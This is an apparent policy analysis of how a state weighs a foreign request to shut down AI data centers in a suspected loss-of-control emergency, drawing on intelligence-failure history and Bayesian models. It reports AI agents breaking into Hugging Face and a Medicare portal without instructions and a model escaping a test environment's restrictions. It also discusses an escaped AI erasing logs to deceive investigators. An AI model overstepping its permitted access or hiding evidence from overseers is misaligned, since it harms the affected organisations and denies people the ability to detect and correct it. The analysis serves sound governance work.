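RAND's exercises show how much a government's response can depend on whom it suspects. Smith and colleagues ran the same scenario, "Robot Insurgency", in four two-hour sessions over two months from spring 2025. Participants played the senior officials who advise the US president on national security, and a facilitator played the National Security Advisor. They first learned that a cyberattack on vehicles, drones, robots, and water and power systems had killed 26 people in Los Angeles, that similar attacks had occurred around the world, and that nobody knew who was responsible. One week later in the scenario, they learned that uncontrolled AI agents had carried out the attack and were spreading worldwide and taking over factories.

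Of the 50 participants, 17 were current or former US officials and 33 were analysts from RAND and elsewhere. The mix varied a lot between sessions, from one official and 11 analysts in the third to only officials in the last.

In every session, participants tried to work out who was behind the attack, because they could not both confront China and cooperate with it. They could treat the attack as an act of war and forestall Chinese moves elsewhere, for example in the Taiwan Strait, or they could work quickly with China to lock down networks.

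If Beijing had asked Washington to shut down several American data centers before anyone had identified the attacker, officials who suspected a rogue AI would have welcomed the request as necessary cooperation, but those who suspected China would have seen it as the second stage of the attack. Participants worried that other states would take advantage of the crisis, and they asked for ways to deter them. They also wanted a back channel to China, set up in advance, for dealing with a rogue AI.

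The exercises did not test this situation directly, because nobody played the Chinese government and the players received no foreign warning. The players also learned after a week that AI agents were to blame, which resolved the uncertainty. In a real suspension request, that information might come from the government under suspicion.

### When protection was a cover

History gives host states some grounds for suspicion. After the 1991 Gulf War, a United Nations commission inspected Iraq for banned weapons, and Iraqi officials accused its inspectors of spying. In March 1999, Barton Gellman reported in the Washington Post that American intelligence services had placed agents and eavesdropping equipment in the inspection teams for three years, without the commission's knowledge, to listen to Iraq's military. Iraq's accusations had been easy to dismiss because it was hiding things from the inspectors,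 including a biological weapons programme that it admitted only in 1995. The inspections had already collapsed when Gellman's report appeared, and Iraq did not readmit inspectors until November 2002. The UN employed the staff of the successor body directly instead of borrowing them from governments.

The CIA used a vaccination campaign in Pakistan to search for Osama bin Laden. A local doctor offered hepatitis B vaccinations in Abbottabad to obtain DNA from children in the house where the agency thought bin Laden was living. The public learned of the ruse in July 2011, and the Taliban used it in propaganda against vaccines. *In Vaccines We Trust?* (Martinez-Bravo and Stegmann, 2022) measured the effect by comparing children due for vaccination before the disclosure with those due after it, in districts with different levels of support for Islamist parties. Vaccination rates fell by 12 to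 20% for each standard deviation of additional support, which is roughly a typical district's distance from the average.

Most of those children had nothing to do with Bin Laden, and their vaccines were genuine. The ruse made parents less willing to trust health workers who had taken no part in it, especially in places where distrust was probably already high. A faked suspension request could likewise make states less willing to trust later, honest requests from other governments. In 2014, the White House said that the CIA would no longer use vaccination programmes as cover, but anyone who already distrusts the agency has little reason to believe such a promise.

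Iran's complaint against the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear sites, is much less well supported. Israel attacked Iranian nuclear facilities on 13 June 2025, and the United States joined on 22 June. Iranian officials claimed that information from inspections had helped the attackers and that a critical IAEA report had prepared the way for them. The agency's head, Rafael Grossi, replied that nobody could believe a report had caused the war and that its contents were not new. He had said publicly that inspectors had no proof of a systematic Iranian effort to build a nuclear weapon. There is no public proof that the agency passed inspection data to the attackers, who had other sources of intelligence, and the main sites had been publicly known for years. The accusation was unproven and hard to disprove, but it was enough to justify ending access. Iran's parliament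 voted on 25 June to suspend cooperation, and the inspectors left in early July.

These cases are better evidence of espionage than of invented emergencies. Iraq had pursued banned weapons, and hepatitis B was a danger to Pakistani children. In both countries, intelligence services exploited worthwhile protective work. A host state that learned from these cases would worry more about spies arriving with the inspectors than about the danger being fictitious. The lesson is limited because a successful fake might never come to light.

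### Telling a real warning from a fake

Suspicion is most reasonable when the sender would gain from a suspension even if there were no danger, and would lose little if the host state later discovered the lie. A rival in a close race meets the first condition. Whether it meets the second depends on how much it cares about being believed in future. The host state might well discover a false warning within weeks by examining its machines, and might then ignore a real warning about an emergency that threatened the sender's own population. A government that expects to live with its rivals for decades should decide that a few weeks of delay are not worth that risk, but one that expects the race to end soon with a single winner might accept it.

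How suspicious a state should be also depends on the terms of the request. A rival gains little from a one-day halt at a single site that the host state carries out itself, but far more from an open-ended shutdown of every large AI data center, with the rival's inspectors deciding when to restart them.

A suspicious host state should look for details that would be hard to fake and that its own technicians can check. A good warning might include a building, an account, a time, and a prediction of which outside machines the system will contact next. Suppose that 80% of real warnings but only 10% of false ones would contain a detail that passed this check. Finding one would multiply the odds that the danger is real by eight, raising the state's credence from 0.14 to 0.57. That is above the threshold, even if fear of sabotage has raised the threshold to 0.44. If the check finds nothing, credence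 drops to about 0.04.

Evidence from people who had no reason to target the host state is also valuable. Hugging Face reported the July 2026 intrusion five days before it learned that OpenAI's agents were responsible, so it could not have invented the attack to harm OpenAI. Similarly, a host state could give more weight to reports from victims in several countries who recorded break-ins before anyone traced them to its territory. States sending a warning can also use costly signals, which are acts that a deceiver would lose too much by imitating.

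Even technical evidence can mislead. A rival with access to the host state's networks could plant false records, or tamper with an AI system to make it misbehave. If the rival had tampered with the system, the warning would be accurate even though the rival caused the problem, and the host state might still need to isolate the system first and deal with the rival afterwards.

A genuine warning may also look suspicious. In a fast-moving emergency, the sender would demand immediate action, withhold evidence to protect its intelligence sources, and perhaps ask for a very broad shutdown because it did not know how far the system had spread. A state faking a warning to cover sabotage would behave in much the same way. Requests could therefore be least convincing in the most dangerous incidents, when senders have no time to improve them.

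A host state that cannot tell whether the warning is genuine can still limit what the requesting state would gain by deceiving it. It can isolate the suspected machines with its own staff, refuse foreign inspectors and software, keep its military networks running, and set the halt to end at a fixed time unless its technicians find something. If this removed the risk of espionage and attack, the compliance threshold would fall from 0.44 back to 0.30. But keeping the requesting state out could make the search less effective, because that state may be the only party that knows what to look for.

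## Distrust after past intelligence failures

A host state can trust a requesting state's intentions and still doubt its competence. In the model, error raises the false-warning rate f just as deceit does, so a host state may refuse even an honest ally whose analysts raise too many false alarms.

How a state requesting a suspension can address this distrust depends on the cause. If the state is suspected of deceit, it has to show that it would gain little from the suspension. That would not help if its past failures were honest mistakes, in which case it has to show how it reached its conclusion so that others can look for errors.

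### Iraq's missing weapons

The United States and Britain invaded Iraq in March 2003 after arguing for months that it had weapons of mass destruction (WMD), meaning nuclear, biological or chemical weapons. According to an official American investigation quoted in JURIST's *WMD intelligence report* (2005), the US had claimed that Iraq had revived its nuclear weapons programme, possessed biological weapons and mobile plants for making them, and was producing and stockpiling chemical weapons. British Prime Minister Tony Blair published a dossier on 24 September 2002 with a foreword asserting that intelligence had established "beyond doubt" that Iraq was still making chemical and biological weapons.

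The search after the invasion of Iraq found no stockpiles of weapons of mass destruction. David Kay, who led the search for its first eight months, had been one of the loudest advocates outside the US government for an invasion, according to SIPRI's *Twenty years ago in Iraq, ignoring the expert weapons inspectors*. An opinion article in the Pakistani newspaper Dawn recounts that when he resigned, he said he believed Iraq had had no such weapons when the war began.

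The official American investigation, the Robb-Silberman commission (2005), told President George W. Bush that the intelligence agencies had been "dead wrong" in almost all their pre-war judgments about Iraq's weapons. The agencies had collected little good information, made serious errors in analysing it, and failed to make clear how much of their analysis rested on assumptions. Virtually all their information on Iraq's supposed mobile biological weapons plants came from one defector, code-named Curveball, who had invented the story. The president's daily briefings made matters worse by using attention-grabbing headlines and repeating questionable data, which can make one weak report look like several.

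In their main estimate of October 2002, quoted in The Vindicator's *U.S. was 'dead wrong'*, the agencies admitted that they lacked specific information on many key aspects of Iraq's programmes. Such caveats tend to disappear as a judgment moves from analysts to ministers, and a host state would probably hear the ministers' version.

The British inquiry reached similar conclusions in more detail. *Statement by Sir John Chilcot* (Chilcot, 2016) described an "ingrained belief" among British officials that Iraq had kept some chemical and biological capabilities and could hide them from United Nations (UN) inspectors. Officials therefore judged Iraq's denials and the inspectors' reports against their own assessments, instead of using the reports to test those assessments. Nobody challenged the assessments, and the government presented them with unjustified certainty. As late as 17 March 2003,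 the chairman of the Joint Intelligence Committee (JIC), which assesses intelligence for the prime minister, was advising Blair that Iraq possessed chemical and biological weapons.

Both inquiries blamed error and overconfidence more than lying. The Robb-Silberman commission found no sign that the agencies had distorted the evidence, although it had no authority to examine how policymakers used what they received. The Conversation's *Chilcot scolds Britain's intelligence community for its role in the Iraq war* concludes that charges that Blair lied seem false, because his foreword reflected what he believed, even though it went beyond what the JIC had assessed. Many outsiders nevertheless took the failure as a reason to doubt motives as well as competence. Huminski (2023) observes in *Russia, Ukraine, and the Future Use of Strategic Intelligence* that the American agencies are widely seen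 as having given way to officials who were eager to invade.

The Iraq war also shows that a state's willingness to take risks based on its intelligence is weak evidence that the intelligence is correct. The United States and Britain risked their troops and reputations on the claim that Iraq had weapons of mass destruction, which was good evidence that they believed it, but the claim was wrong.

### The Commons vote on Syria

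Ten years later, the British government needed Parliament to believe an intelligence assessment. On 21 August 2013, a chemical attack near Damascus killed hundreds of people. Prime Minister David Cameron recalled the House of Commons on 29 August to debate a motion accepting that military action might be necessary. The motion also committed the government to wait for UN inspectors and hold a second vote before British forces took part.

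In the debate recorded in Hansard's *House of Commons* (2013), Cameron said that Iraq had "well and truly poisoned" public opinion, and that he had told US President Barack Obama that Britain would therefore have to proceed in steps. He argued that Syria was different because most of the evidence was public, including at least 95 videos and hospital reports of about 3,600 patients with symptoms of chemical poisoning. Even the Syrian government agreed that an attack had taken place. The JIC judged it "highly likely" that the government was responsible and saw no plausible alternative, but Cameron conceded that nobody could be 100% certain.

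Some members of Parliament wanted to see more evidence. Lewis (2013), in *Syria Chemical Weapons Debate*, noted that the Joint Intelligence Committee could not explain why the Syrian president would have ordered the attack, and asked Cameron to show the secret intelligence to the members of a parliamentary committee who had clearance for it. The opposition Labour Party proposed stricter conditions, including findings by the UN inspectors and a vote in the Security Council (Full Fact, *Syria*). But the inspectors' mandate was to establish whether chemical weapons had been used, not who had used them, so the intelligence agencies would still have had to answer the disputed question.

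The House rejected Labour's amendment by 332 votes to 220 and then the government's motion by 285 to 272, according to UK Parliament's *House of Commons debate on Syria* (2013). The margin on the second vote was only 13, so distrust of intelligence may well have decided the outcome. Iraq also influenced members in another way. Herbert's *Chemical Weapons in Syria*, a member's account written that week, describes Iraq's "long shadow" as a fear of another long and costly war, which could lead even someone who fully accepted the evidence to vote no. A past failure can therefore make people expect more harm from acting on a warning, as well as making them less confident that the warning is true.

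These members were judging their own government's case for using force, which is much harder to reverse than a suspension. A host state might therefore accept weaker evidence for a short halt. But it would be judging a case made by other states, probably with far less public evidence than the Commons had.

### Warnings before the invasion of Ukraine

In autumn 2021, American intelligence agencies correctly concluded that Russia was preparing to invade Ukraine. *Out of the Shadows* (Jones, 2026) recounts how Avril Haines, the US director of national intelligence, briefed the ambassadors of the 30 NATO members in mid-November. Britain, Canada and the Baltic states agreed with her. French and German officials questioned why Russia would invade and doubted that it had enough troops in place to occupy the country. Others thought the Russian troop build-up was an exercise or an attempt at intimidation.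 The allies asked for more proof and received some, but France and Germany remained unconvinced. US agencies seldom share raw intelligence, such as intercepted messages, because a leak could expose their sources.

France and Germany doubted American warnings that Russia would invade Ukraine, partly because of Iraq. A Washington Post account excerpted in Lawyers, Guns & Money's *The Road to War* (2022) reports that Paris and Berlin remembered emphatic American claims about Iraqi weapons. Some officials also recalled that Washington had just greatly overestimated how long Afghanistan's government would survive. Seenthis quotes François Heisbourg, a longtime adviser to French officials, as saying that American intelligence "was considered to be prone to political manipulation". Huminski adds that Washington's refusal to share all its intelligence fed these doubts, and that the French and German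 services were less able to check the claims because they had less access to Russian secrets.

Several of the doubters might well have disbelieved the warning even without the intelligence failure over Iraq. Gustafson, Lomas and Wagner (2024), in *Intelligence warning in the Ukraine war, Autumn 2021*, report that French military intelligence had a clear picture of the Russian build-up. Its analysts thought that conquering Ukraine would have a "monstrous cost" and that Russia had other options. They were right about the cost but wrongly assumed it would deter Russian President Vladimir Putin. Attributing one's own reasoning to an adversary in this way is known as mirror-imaging. Intelligence from NATO allies changed the analysts' minds only on the evening before the attack.

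Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky, also believed that Putin was bluffing. He complained that the warnings lacked detail, and he feared that repeating them would cause panic and wreck the economy. Ukraine's own military intelligence chief was publicly predicting an attack in January or February 2022, so distrust of foreign intelligence cannot have been the main reason for Zelensky's doubts. A host state's leader could similarly have domestic reasons to disbelieve a warning that the country's own experts accept.

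US President Joe Biden decided to release some of the intelligence. On 3 December 2021, the Washington Post published material from a declassified document with satellite photographs. The material indicated that Russia was planning an offensive with up to 175,000 troops. Later disclosures described Russian plans to install former Ukrainian officials in power and to fake a video as a pretext for war. Officials did not reveal how they had learned this, but outsiders could check some of it. Chatham House's *The interconnected impacts of the Iraq war* (2023) notes that journalists and independent organisations can now use satellite images to verify government claims. The images showed tanks and field hospitals, but they could not show what Putin intended to do with them.

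The evidence persuaded only some of the doubters. According to Jones, after about a month of briefings the allies accepted that each government could keep its own view of the intelligence, but all of them would start planning in case the Americans were right. A host state that received a suspension request could similarly send engineers to the site and prepare the shutdown while it decided whether to believe the warning.

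Russia invaded Ukraine on 24 February 2022. In March, the head of French military intelligence lost his post, reportedly for inadequate briefings on the threat. Bruno Kahl, the head of Germany's foreign intelligence service, was visiting Ukraine when the invasion began and had to be rescued. He said in May 2023 that the Americans and British had been a "little more courageous" in their assessments and had got the timing right after getting it wrong before. A commentary on a Tufts University site quotes US Secretary of State Antony Blinken's claim that disclosure had delayed the invasion by at least a week. Huminski doubts that disclosure could have prevented it.

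Gustafson and colleagues conclude that warning of Russia's 2022 invasion of Ukraine at least partially restored the domestic reputation of American and British intelligence. But the same agencies had expected Kyiv to fall quickly. The director of the US Defense Intelligence Agency admitted that questioning Ukraine's will to fight had been "a bad assessment". Predicting how hard people will fight takes different skills from counting troops. Similarly, in an AI emergency, an agency might trace an intrusion to the right building and still misjudge what the AI system there would do next.

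### The cost of a false alarm

Suppose a host state knows of 20 occasions when there was no danger, and the sender raised a false alarm on one of them. The host state might put the sender's error rate at 1 in 20, or 0.05. With p at 0.05 and t at 0.95, its credence in a new warning would be 0.50. If that warning turns out to be false, the error rate rises to 2 in 21, or about 0.095, and credence in the next warning falls to about 0.34. Another false alarm would raise the error rate to 3 in 22 and reduce credence to 0.27, below the compliance threshold of 0.30.

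Trust would return slowly, because after the second false alarm it would take 19 more quiet occasions without another to bring the estimated error rate back to 0.05. A long record gives some protection. If a sender had raised 5 false alarms in 100 quiet occasions, one more would lower credence only from 0.50 to 0.46. No government has such a record for AI emergencies, so an early mistake would greatly reduce trust.

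A correct warning restores less trust than one might expect. Strictly, it is evidence only about t, the chance of a warning when the danger is real, and t has little effect on the host state's credence in a new warning. The Ukraine warnings should raise that credence further only if the host state takes them as a sign that American intelligence has become more reliable in general.

People do not always react to false alarms as this arithmetic implies. Disaster researchers call a weaker response to warnings after false alarms the "cry wolf" effect, and disagree about its size. Kevin Simmons and Daniel Sutter, in *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties* (2009), found that tornadoes in the United States killed more people in areas where a larger share of recent warnings had been false. An increase of one standard deviation in that share was associated with 12 to 29% more deaths.

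Other studies found little or no effect. Kirstin Dow and Susan Cutter's *Crying Wolf* (1998) surveyed South Carolina residents after officials had ordered evacuations for two hurricanes in 1996 that both came ashore in North Carolina. The first false alarm had little influence on how people responded to the second hurricane. *Cry Wolf Effect?* (2019), by JungKyu Rhys Lim, Brooke Fisher Liu and Michael Egnoto, surveyed 4,162 people in the southeastern United States. The actual share of false tornado warnings in a county did not predict whether its residents took shelter, perhaps partly because they thought the warnings were more accurate than they were.

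Governments probably behave more like the Bayesian calculation than these households do. Sheltering from a tornado is little trouble for a family, whereas a suspension could cost billions, and officials have records of a sender's past mistakes. Before the invasion of Ukraine, American officials had suggested 20 January and 16 February as likely dates, and both passed without an invasion. Kahl was still alluding to earlier errors more than a year after the war had proved the main warning right. But he is one official defending his agency's record, and nobody appears to have measured the effect among governments.

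A successful suspension could also look like a false alarm. Russia's invasion of Ukraine settled, within months, the argument over whether warnings of it were right. But if a host state switches off a data center and no disaster follows, its citizens may conclude that there was never any danger, unless technicians find the AI system and can show what it was doing.

Requesting states can limit the damage by stating how uncertain they are. In *The Cry Wolf Effect and Weather-Related Decision Making* (2015), Jared LeClerc and Susan Joslyn had participants decide whether to salt roads on a computer's advice. Making false alarms slightly rarer had no significant effect, but telling participants the probability of freezing made them follow the advice more often and make better decisions. A state that gives a probability of 40% is also not discredited if the danger proves unreal. Gustafson and colleagues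 worry about the opposite habit, quoting an official who said of releases about Russia that "it doesn't have to be solid intelligence". Governments that publish weak claims to win an argument with one adversary may not be believed in a later emergency.

### Why AI evidence is hard to show

A warning about AI would be harder to verify than the warnings about Ukraine, when anyone with satellite images could see Russian tanks. From outside, a dangerous AI system may look like any other work in a data center. The best evidence is in the logs of the companies that built the model or rent out the machines, while the requesting state may have only the traces left on victims' computers. If the company is in the host state, the host state may be better able to confirm the danger than the requesting state, but it has to trust what the company provides. Companies can also be slow to share what they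 know, as OpenAI was in notifying Australia.

Sharing evidence is also more awkward than it was over Ukraine. The United States withheld raw intelligence from its allies because it might leak to Russia. A state requesting a suspension may have to show its evidence to the government it spied on. Convincing evidence might reveal that the requesting state has access to the host state's data centers, and how it got in. The host state would then close that route, and might consider the intrusion more urgent than the AI system. A description of how the system broke into a hospital's network could also help criminals do the same before anyone had fixed the flaw. If the system can read its operators' messages, it might learn what investigators know. Independent experts could examine the evidence in confidence, but they would need time and the trust of both governments.

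Attribution also takes time. Hugging Face needed five days and OpenAI's help to learn whose agent had attacked it. Participants in Smith and colleagues' RAND exercises named rapid analysis of AI systems and cyberattacks as a priority. A requesting state that waits for a firm attribution may warn too late, but naming the wrong data center would discredit its next warning.

The AI system may also falsify the records. Suppose the host state thinks there is a 34% chance that a warning is true, and its technicians search the logs for the intrusion the warning describes. If they would find signs of one after 80% of true warnings and 10% of false ones, finding nothing should lower the chance to 10%. If the system can erase the evidence, so that they would find signs after only 40% of true warnings, finding nothing should lower the chance only to 26%. The host state would still refuse despite that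 remaining risk.

A requesting state might reply that the clean logs prove how deceptive the system is. Officials who were sure that Iraq had the weapons could explain an empty site in the same way, as successful concealment. If an intrusion would have been more likely to leave traces than a false alarm, clean logs are some evidence against the warning. The requesting state can avoid repeating the mistake by looking for records that the system could not have altered, such as those that internet carriers or victims keep on separate machines, and by saying before it looks what result would count against the warning.

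## Doubt that an AI system could be that dangerous

A host state may trust the requesting state's motives and its analysts and still refuse, because it thought the danger improbable before the warning. In the model, this doubt is a low prior p. If p is 0.005 instead of 0.05, the base-case warning raises the host state's credence only to about 0.05, far below the compliance threshold of 0.30. A warning from an ally with a false-warning rate of 2% would raise it to 0.19, and the rate would have to be about 1% to reach the threshold.

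The prior, p, combines the government's estimate of the chance that any AI system could escape human control and do great harm with its estimate of the chance that, if so, such a system is running on its territory now. If the first is one in two and the second is one in ten, p is 0.05. A government could arrive at 0.005 because it thinks AI almost certainly cannot do this, or because it accepts that AI can but thinks such a system is almost certainly not running on its territory. A demonstration on its own machines might persuade a government that doubts AI could be this dangerous, but one that already accepts the danger needs evidence that such a system is running in a particular building.

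Doubt about how much harm an escaped system would do raises the compliance threshold. Officials might believe that an AI agent is loose but expect it to do no more damage than a gang of criminal hackers. If they put the harm H at $1,000 billion instead of $2,000 billion, the threshold doubles to 0.60. If they put H below $600 billion, the threshold exceeds 1, so no evidence of an escape could justify a suspension.

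### What the public fears

Pollsters mostly ask about AI in general. In spring 2025, Pew Research Center surveyed adults in 25 countries and found that a median of 34% were more concerned than excited about the growing use of AI in daily life (*How People Around the World View AI*, 2025). The share was about half in the United States, Italy, Australia, Brazil and Greece, but only 19% in India and 16% in South Korea (Axios, *Americans lead the world in AI anxiety*, 2025). In a Pew survey of 3,488 Americans in June 2026, 52% were more concerned, up from 37% in 2021 (*Young adults concerned about AI*).

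Two surveys of 37 countries, published in September 2026, measured attitudes to AI, but their results don't show how many people think an AI system could escape. *Globally, More People Expect AI to Cause Job Loss Than Growth* (Lippert, 2026) reports pessimism about jobs and economic inequality. Gallup's *AI Optimism Globally Widespread Despite Uneven Use* (Diego-Rosell, 2026) reports that optimism outweighs concern, and *Adults worldwide feel more positive on AI, poll finds* (Chalfant, 2026) adds that positive feelings were more common than negative ones in 34 of the countries. These results are compatible, because someone can enjoy using AI and expect other people to lose their jobs because of it. Both surveys found particularly high concern in rich or Western countries.

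How worried a country appears to be about AI can depend heavily on the survey question. Brazil was among the most worried countries in Pew's 2025 survey, but among the most hopeful when the research firm Public First asked more than 18,000 people in 15 countries whether AI would make society better or worse. GZERO Media's *AI becomes a top global concern* reports that many respondents in the Public First poll described AI "taking control" as a major source of anxiety, and that just over a third ranked AI development among their top concerns for the next five years.

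When pollsters ask about catastrophe, the answers vary with the wording. Ready Research's *AI Public Opinion Polling*, which pools results from many polls, reports average agreement of 61.6% on questions about concern over superintelligence and loss of control, 49.2% on concern about extinction or catastrophe, and 28.2% on whether AI poses an extinction risk. The questions come from different sets of countries, so the gaps are only a rough guide, but people seem more willing to say they are concerned about a disaster than to say it is likely. In September 2026, about two-thirds of Americans saw at least a moderate risk of AI destroying humanity, according to The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026). YouGov's *English-speaking Western countries more negative about AI than Western Europeans* reports that a year earlier, respondents in several Western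 countries ranked AI low among likely causes of human extinction, although many disliked AI for other reasons.

Public opinion would also have little time to influence the decision. A few officials would have to answer a suspension request within hours or days, probably before most voters had heard of it. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025) argues for engaging the public because policymakers in democracies respond to public opinion, which may be true of legislation that takes months or years.

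### What officials believe

The best figures on officials' views come from the United States. Tkeshelashvili, Verma and colleagues (2026), in *AI and the Future of National Security*, surveyed 111 national security practitioners, 87% of whom had worked for the US government. Their median estimate of the probability that AI would operate outside human control within ten years was 33%, and the middle half of the answers ran from 15% to 75%.

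Such differences are large enough to reverse the decision. Spread evenly over ten years, a 33% chance is about 4% a year, close to the prior in the base case. Suppose the sender has a 10% chance of issuing a false warning in any year without danger. After a warning, an official at the median should then have a credence of 0.28, just below the threshold. The credence should be 0.13 for an official who began at 15% and 0.59 for one who began at 75%. This conversion is crude. The danger could arise in any country, so the prior for one host state should be lower. On the other hand, the Institute for Security and Technology, which ran the survey, describes the question in its online summary as one about losing control with no way to regain it, and less permanent losses of control are presumably more likely.

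The survey probably overstates how worried American officials are. The researchers recruited respondents through professional networks, and 93% of them had already worked on AI policy, risk or strategy. The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on the dangers of advanced AI, supported the project. The survey closed on 15 July, the day before Hugging Face disclosed its intrusion, so respondents answered before the summer's incidents became widely known. No comparable survey of officials in China, Europe or the Gulf appears to exist.

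Some of the practitioners dismissed artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with human-level ability in all domains, as a notion that companies use to attract investment. Others complained that the government depends on industry for technical knowledge and is poorly equipped to tell hype from reality. An official who has heard years of exaggerated sales talk has some reason to doubt a warning that a commercial product has become uncontrollable. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues also found that respondents saw no established process for deciding how to respond to signs of lost control, so even officials who believed the warning might not know who should act on it.

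### What governments have said

Beijing has planned for losing control of AI. In September 2024, a Chinese standards committee guided by the internet regulator published an AI safety framework. According to The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026), the framework's drafters could not rule out that future AI might acquire outside resources, copy itself, become self-aware and compete with humans for control. The September 2025 version added that a sudden leap in intelligence might precede this, and it made preventing loss of control a governing principle. Zhang, Kodama and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China*, note that the National Emergency Response Plan of February 2025 lists AI security incidents alongside earthquakes and infectious diseases. In May 2026, regulators issued guidelines asking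 developers to get better at detecting and blocking improper behaviour by AI agents. President Xi Jinping said in July that AI should "always remain under human control".

Beijing could still doubt a warning about a Chinese data center. The safety framework is not binding, and its most alarming passages concern future systems. Zhang and colleagues find that China's current rules mainly target harmful content and security problems and focus less on preventing catastrophes. In September 2026, while Beijing was rejecting a slowdown, an essay on AI risks by the state security minister, Chen Yixin, singled out two American models, Anthropic's Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber, as possible threats to China's critical infrastructure.

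A government that believes the danger comes from foreign models may mistake a malfunction at home for a foreign attack. Xiao Qian warns in *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S* (Xiao, Sun and colleagues, 2026), a collection of essays from Tsinghua University, that governments may find it increasingly hard to distinguish technical failure, unintended escalation and deliberate attack. Chinese officials could therefore accept all the evidence that something is wrong in a data center and still reject the requesting state's explanation. They could also dismiss the request as an excuse. *China narrows AI gap, challenges US influence* (Zheng, 2026) reports that Xi, at the conference where he called for human control, also criticised the "overextension of the concept of national security".

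President Trump's public position has shifted. On 14 September 2026, the Associated Press reported that he had called fears of AI destroying humanity a "hoax". In early November, according to Reuters, he said "I don't mind guardrails", as long as they did not leave the country far behind China. Bloomberg reported later that month that he had told foreign leaders that AI needed careful management but that he opposed robust regulation. A president can accept guardrails against fraud or cyberattacks without thinking loss of control is likely, so these remarks are weak evidence of how the White House would respond to a suspension request. Some American states have addressed the danger more explicitly. California's AI safety law, signed in September 2025, requires large developers to explain how they manage catastrophic risks, including the risk that a model evades its developer's control.

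The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, also lists loss of control as one of four risks that deserve special attention. India's government included it among the risks in its AI governance guidelines of November 2025. In August 2026, the Chinese model Kimi K3 got around the restrictions of a test environment at the British government's AI Security Institute. In November 2023, 28 countries and the EU had already signed the Bletchley Declaration, which acknowledges that advanced AI could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm", including through unintended problems of control. The signatories included Britain, China, the United States, India, Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates.

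A requesting state would gain little by quoting these documents to a reluctant host state. Signing a declaration about future risks required almost nothing of the signatories and did not commit them to any estimate of probability. A government can sincerely believe that loss of control is one of the gravest dangers of the century and that it is very unlikely to be happening this week in one of its own data centers.

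### Where the experts disagree

Host-state officials who ask scientists whether an AI system could be that dangerous will get differing answers. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, written by more than 100 experts led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, appeared in February, before the summer's incidents. It concludes that the systems of the time lacked the capabilities to cause a loss of control but were improving in relevant ones, such as working autonomously. It also describes wide disagreement among experts about how likely a loss of control is.

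Part of the dispute concerns how capable AI can become with current methods. In the Tsinghua collection, Lu Chuanying cites the disagreement between Yann LeCun and Demis Hassabis over whether large models can lead to AGI. LeCun, a Turing Award winner, argues that language models understand too little about the physical world and plan too poorly. Hassabis, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, is more optimistic about building on them. But a system need not match humans at everything to be dangerous. The agents that broke into Hugging Face and the Australian Medicare portal only had to be good at hacking, so a host state could face an emergency even if LeCun is right about AGI.

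The experts also disagree about whether an AI system would resist control. LeCun holds that an intelligent system has no desire to dominate unless people build one in. Hinton and Bengio reply that a system can seek resources and avoid being switched off simply because this helps it reach whatever goal it has. The Hugging Face intrusion partly fits their argument, since the agents broke into another company's computers to do well on a test. However, OpenAI was testing the agents' ability to attack, and it could still stop them.

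In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor doubt that even very capable AI would overwhelm human institutions. They argue that a system's power depends on what people connect it to, and that familiar engineering precautions such as limited access, monitoring and automatic circuit-breakers can keep it in check. A host state that agreed might readily isolate a few machines but see no reason to switch off every large AI site in the country. Many people who build the most advanced systems are less confident that human control will last. In August 2026, more than 1,000 researchers and engineers at leading AI companies signed an open letter warning that progress could accelerate "beyond our ability to understand or control the resulting systems" (quoted by Tkeshelashvili and colleagues).

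Surveys of experts do not settle whether an AI system could be that dangerous. Only 3% of the AI researchers surveyed for RAI UK's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* named out-of-control AI that threatens human existence as their greatest worry. But a researcher could put the probability of losing control at 10% and still worry more about disinformation. Surveys of AI safety specialists are biased toward greater concern. A commenter on *Survey of AI safety leaders on x-risk, AGI timelines*, which polled people at a summit on existential security, pointed out that researchers who worry mainly about present-day harms would be unlikely to attend.

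How a government combines conflicting advice can decide whether it suspends. Suppose half of its advisers put p at 10% and the other half at 0.1%. The ordinary average is about 5%, which gives a credence of 0.34 after the base-case warning, so the host state suspends. Some forecasters prefer a geometric average, in which an estimate ten times too high cancels one ten times too low. That average is about 1%, which gives a credence of 0.09, so the state refuses. Neither method is obviously wrong, and a leader in a hurry would probably use neither and listen to whichever adviser seemed most trustworthy.

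### Whether the incidents of 2026 changed minds

Summer 2026 brought the first widely reported cases of AI agents breaking into real systems without instructions to do so. A US House subcommittee requested a briefing from OpenAI, and a group of state attorneys general told the company to preserve its records. Australia went further, with its inquiry and its plans for a safety law. But Trump made his "hoax" remark about two months after the Hugging Face intrusion became public, and reports of his later, milder comments don't attribute them to the incidents. China had adopted its safety framework long before the incidents. No government appears to have said publicly that they made it think a catastrophic loss of control more likely.

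One reason for doubt may be that the incidents did little lasting damage. A careful government could treat an escape without serious harm as evidence either for or against the danger. Suppose two governments both start with a 10% credence that AI could get catastrophically out of control. Both think that, if it could, there would be a 48% chance of seeing a harmless escape by now. They differ only on how likely such an escape would be if AI were manageable. One government thinks escapes would then be fairly rare and puts the chance at 38%, so the incident raises its credence to about 12%. The other regards minor escapes as a normal part of testing new software and puts the chance at 67%, so the same incident lowers its credence to about 7%.

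Psychologists have found that near misses tend to reassure people. In *How Near-Miss Events Amplify or Attenuate Risky Decision Making* (2012), Catherine Tinsley, Robin Dillon and Matthew Cronin gave participants hypothetical decisions about hazards such as hurricanes and deep-water oil drilling. Participants who saw an earlier near miss as a disaster that did not happen underestimated the danger and took more risks. When the researchers presented a near miss as a disaster that almost happened, participants took more precautions. Governments, unlike the individuals in these experiments, have analysts who could correct such errors, but the analysts would need to know how close an incident came to causing harm.

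Developers may not know this, or may be reluctant to publish it. A government that heard only that the agent in the Medicare breach had taken no patient records might conclude that safeguards had worked. It might think otherwise if it also learned that the agent had lacked the usual safeguards and that OpenAI had discovered the breach only weeks later.

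## Sovereignty and the absence of a legal duty to comply

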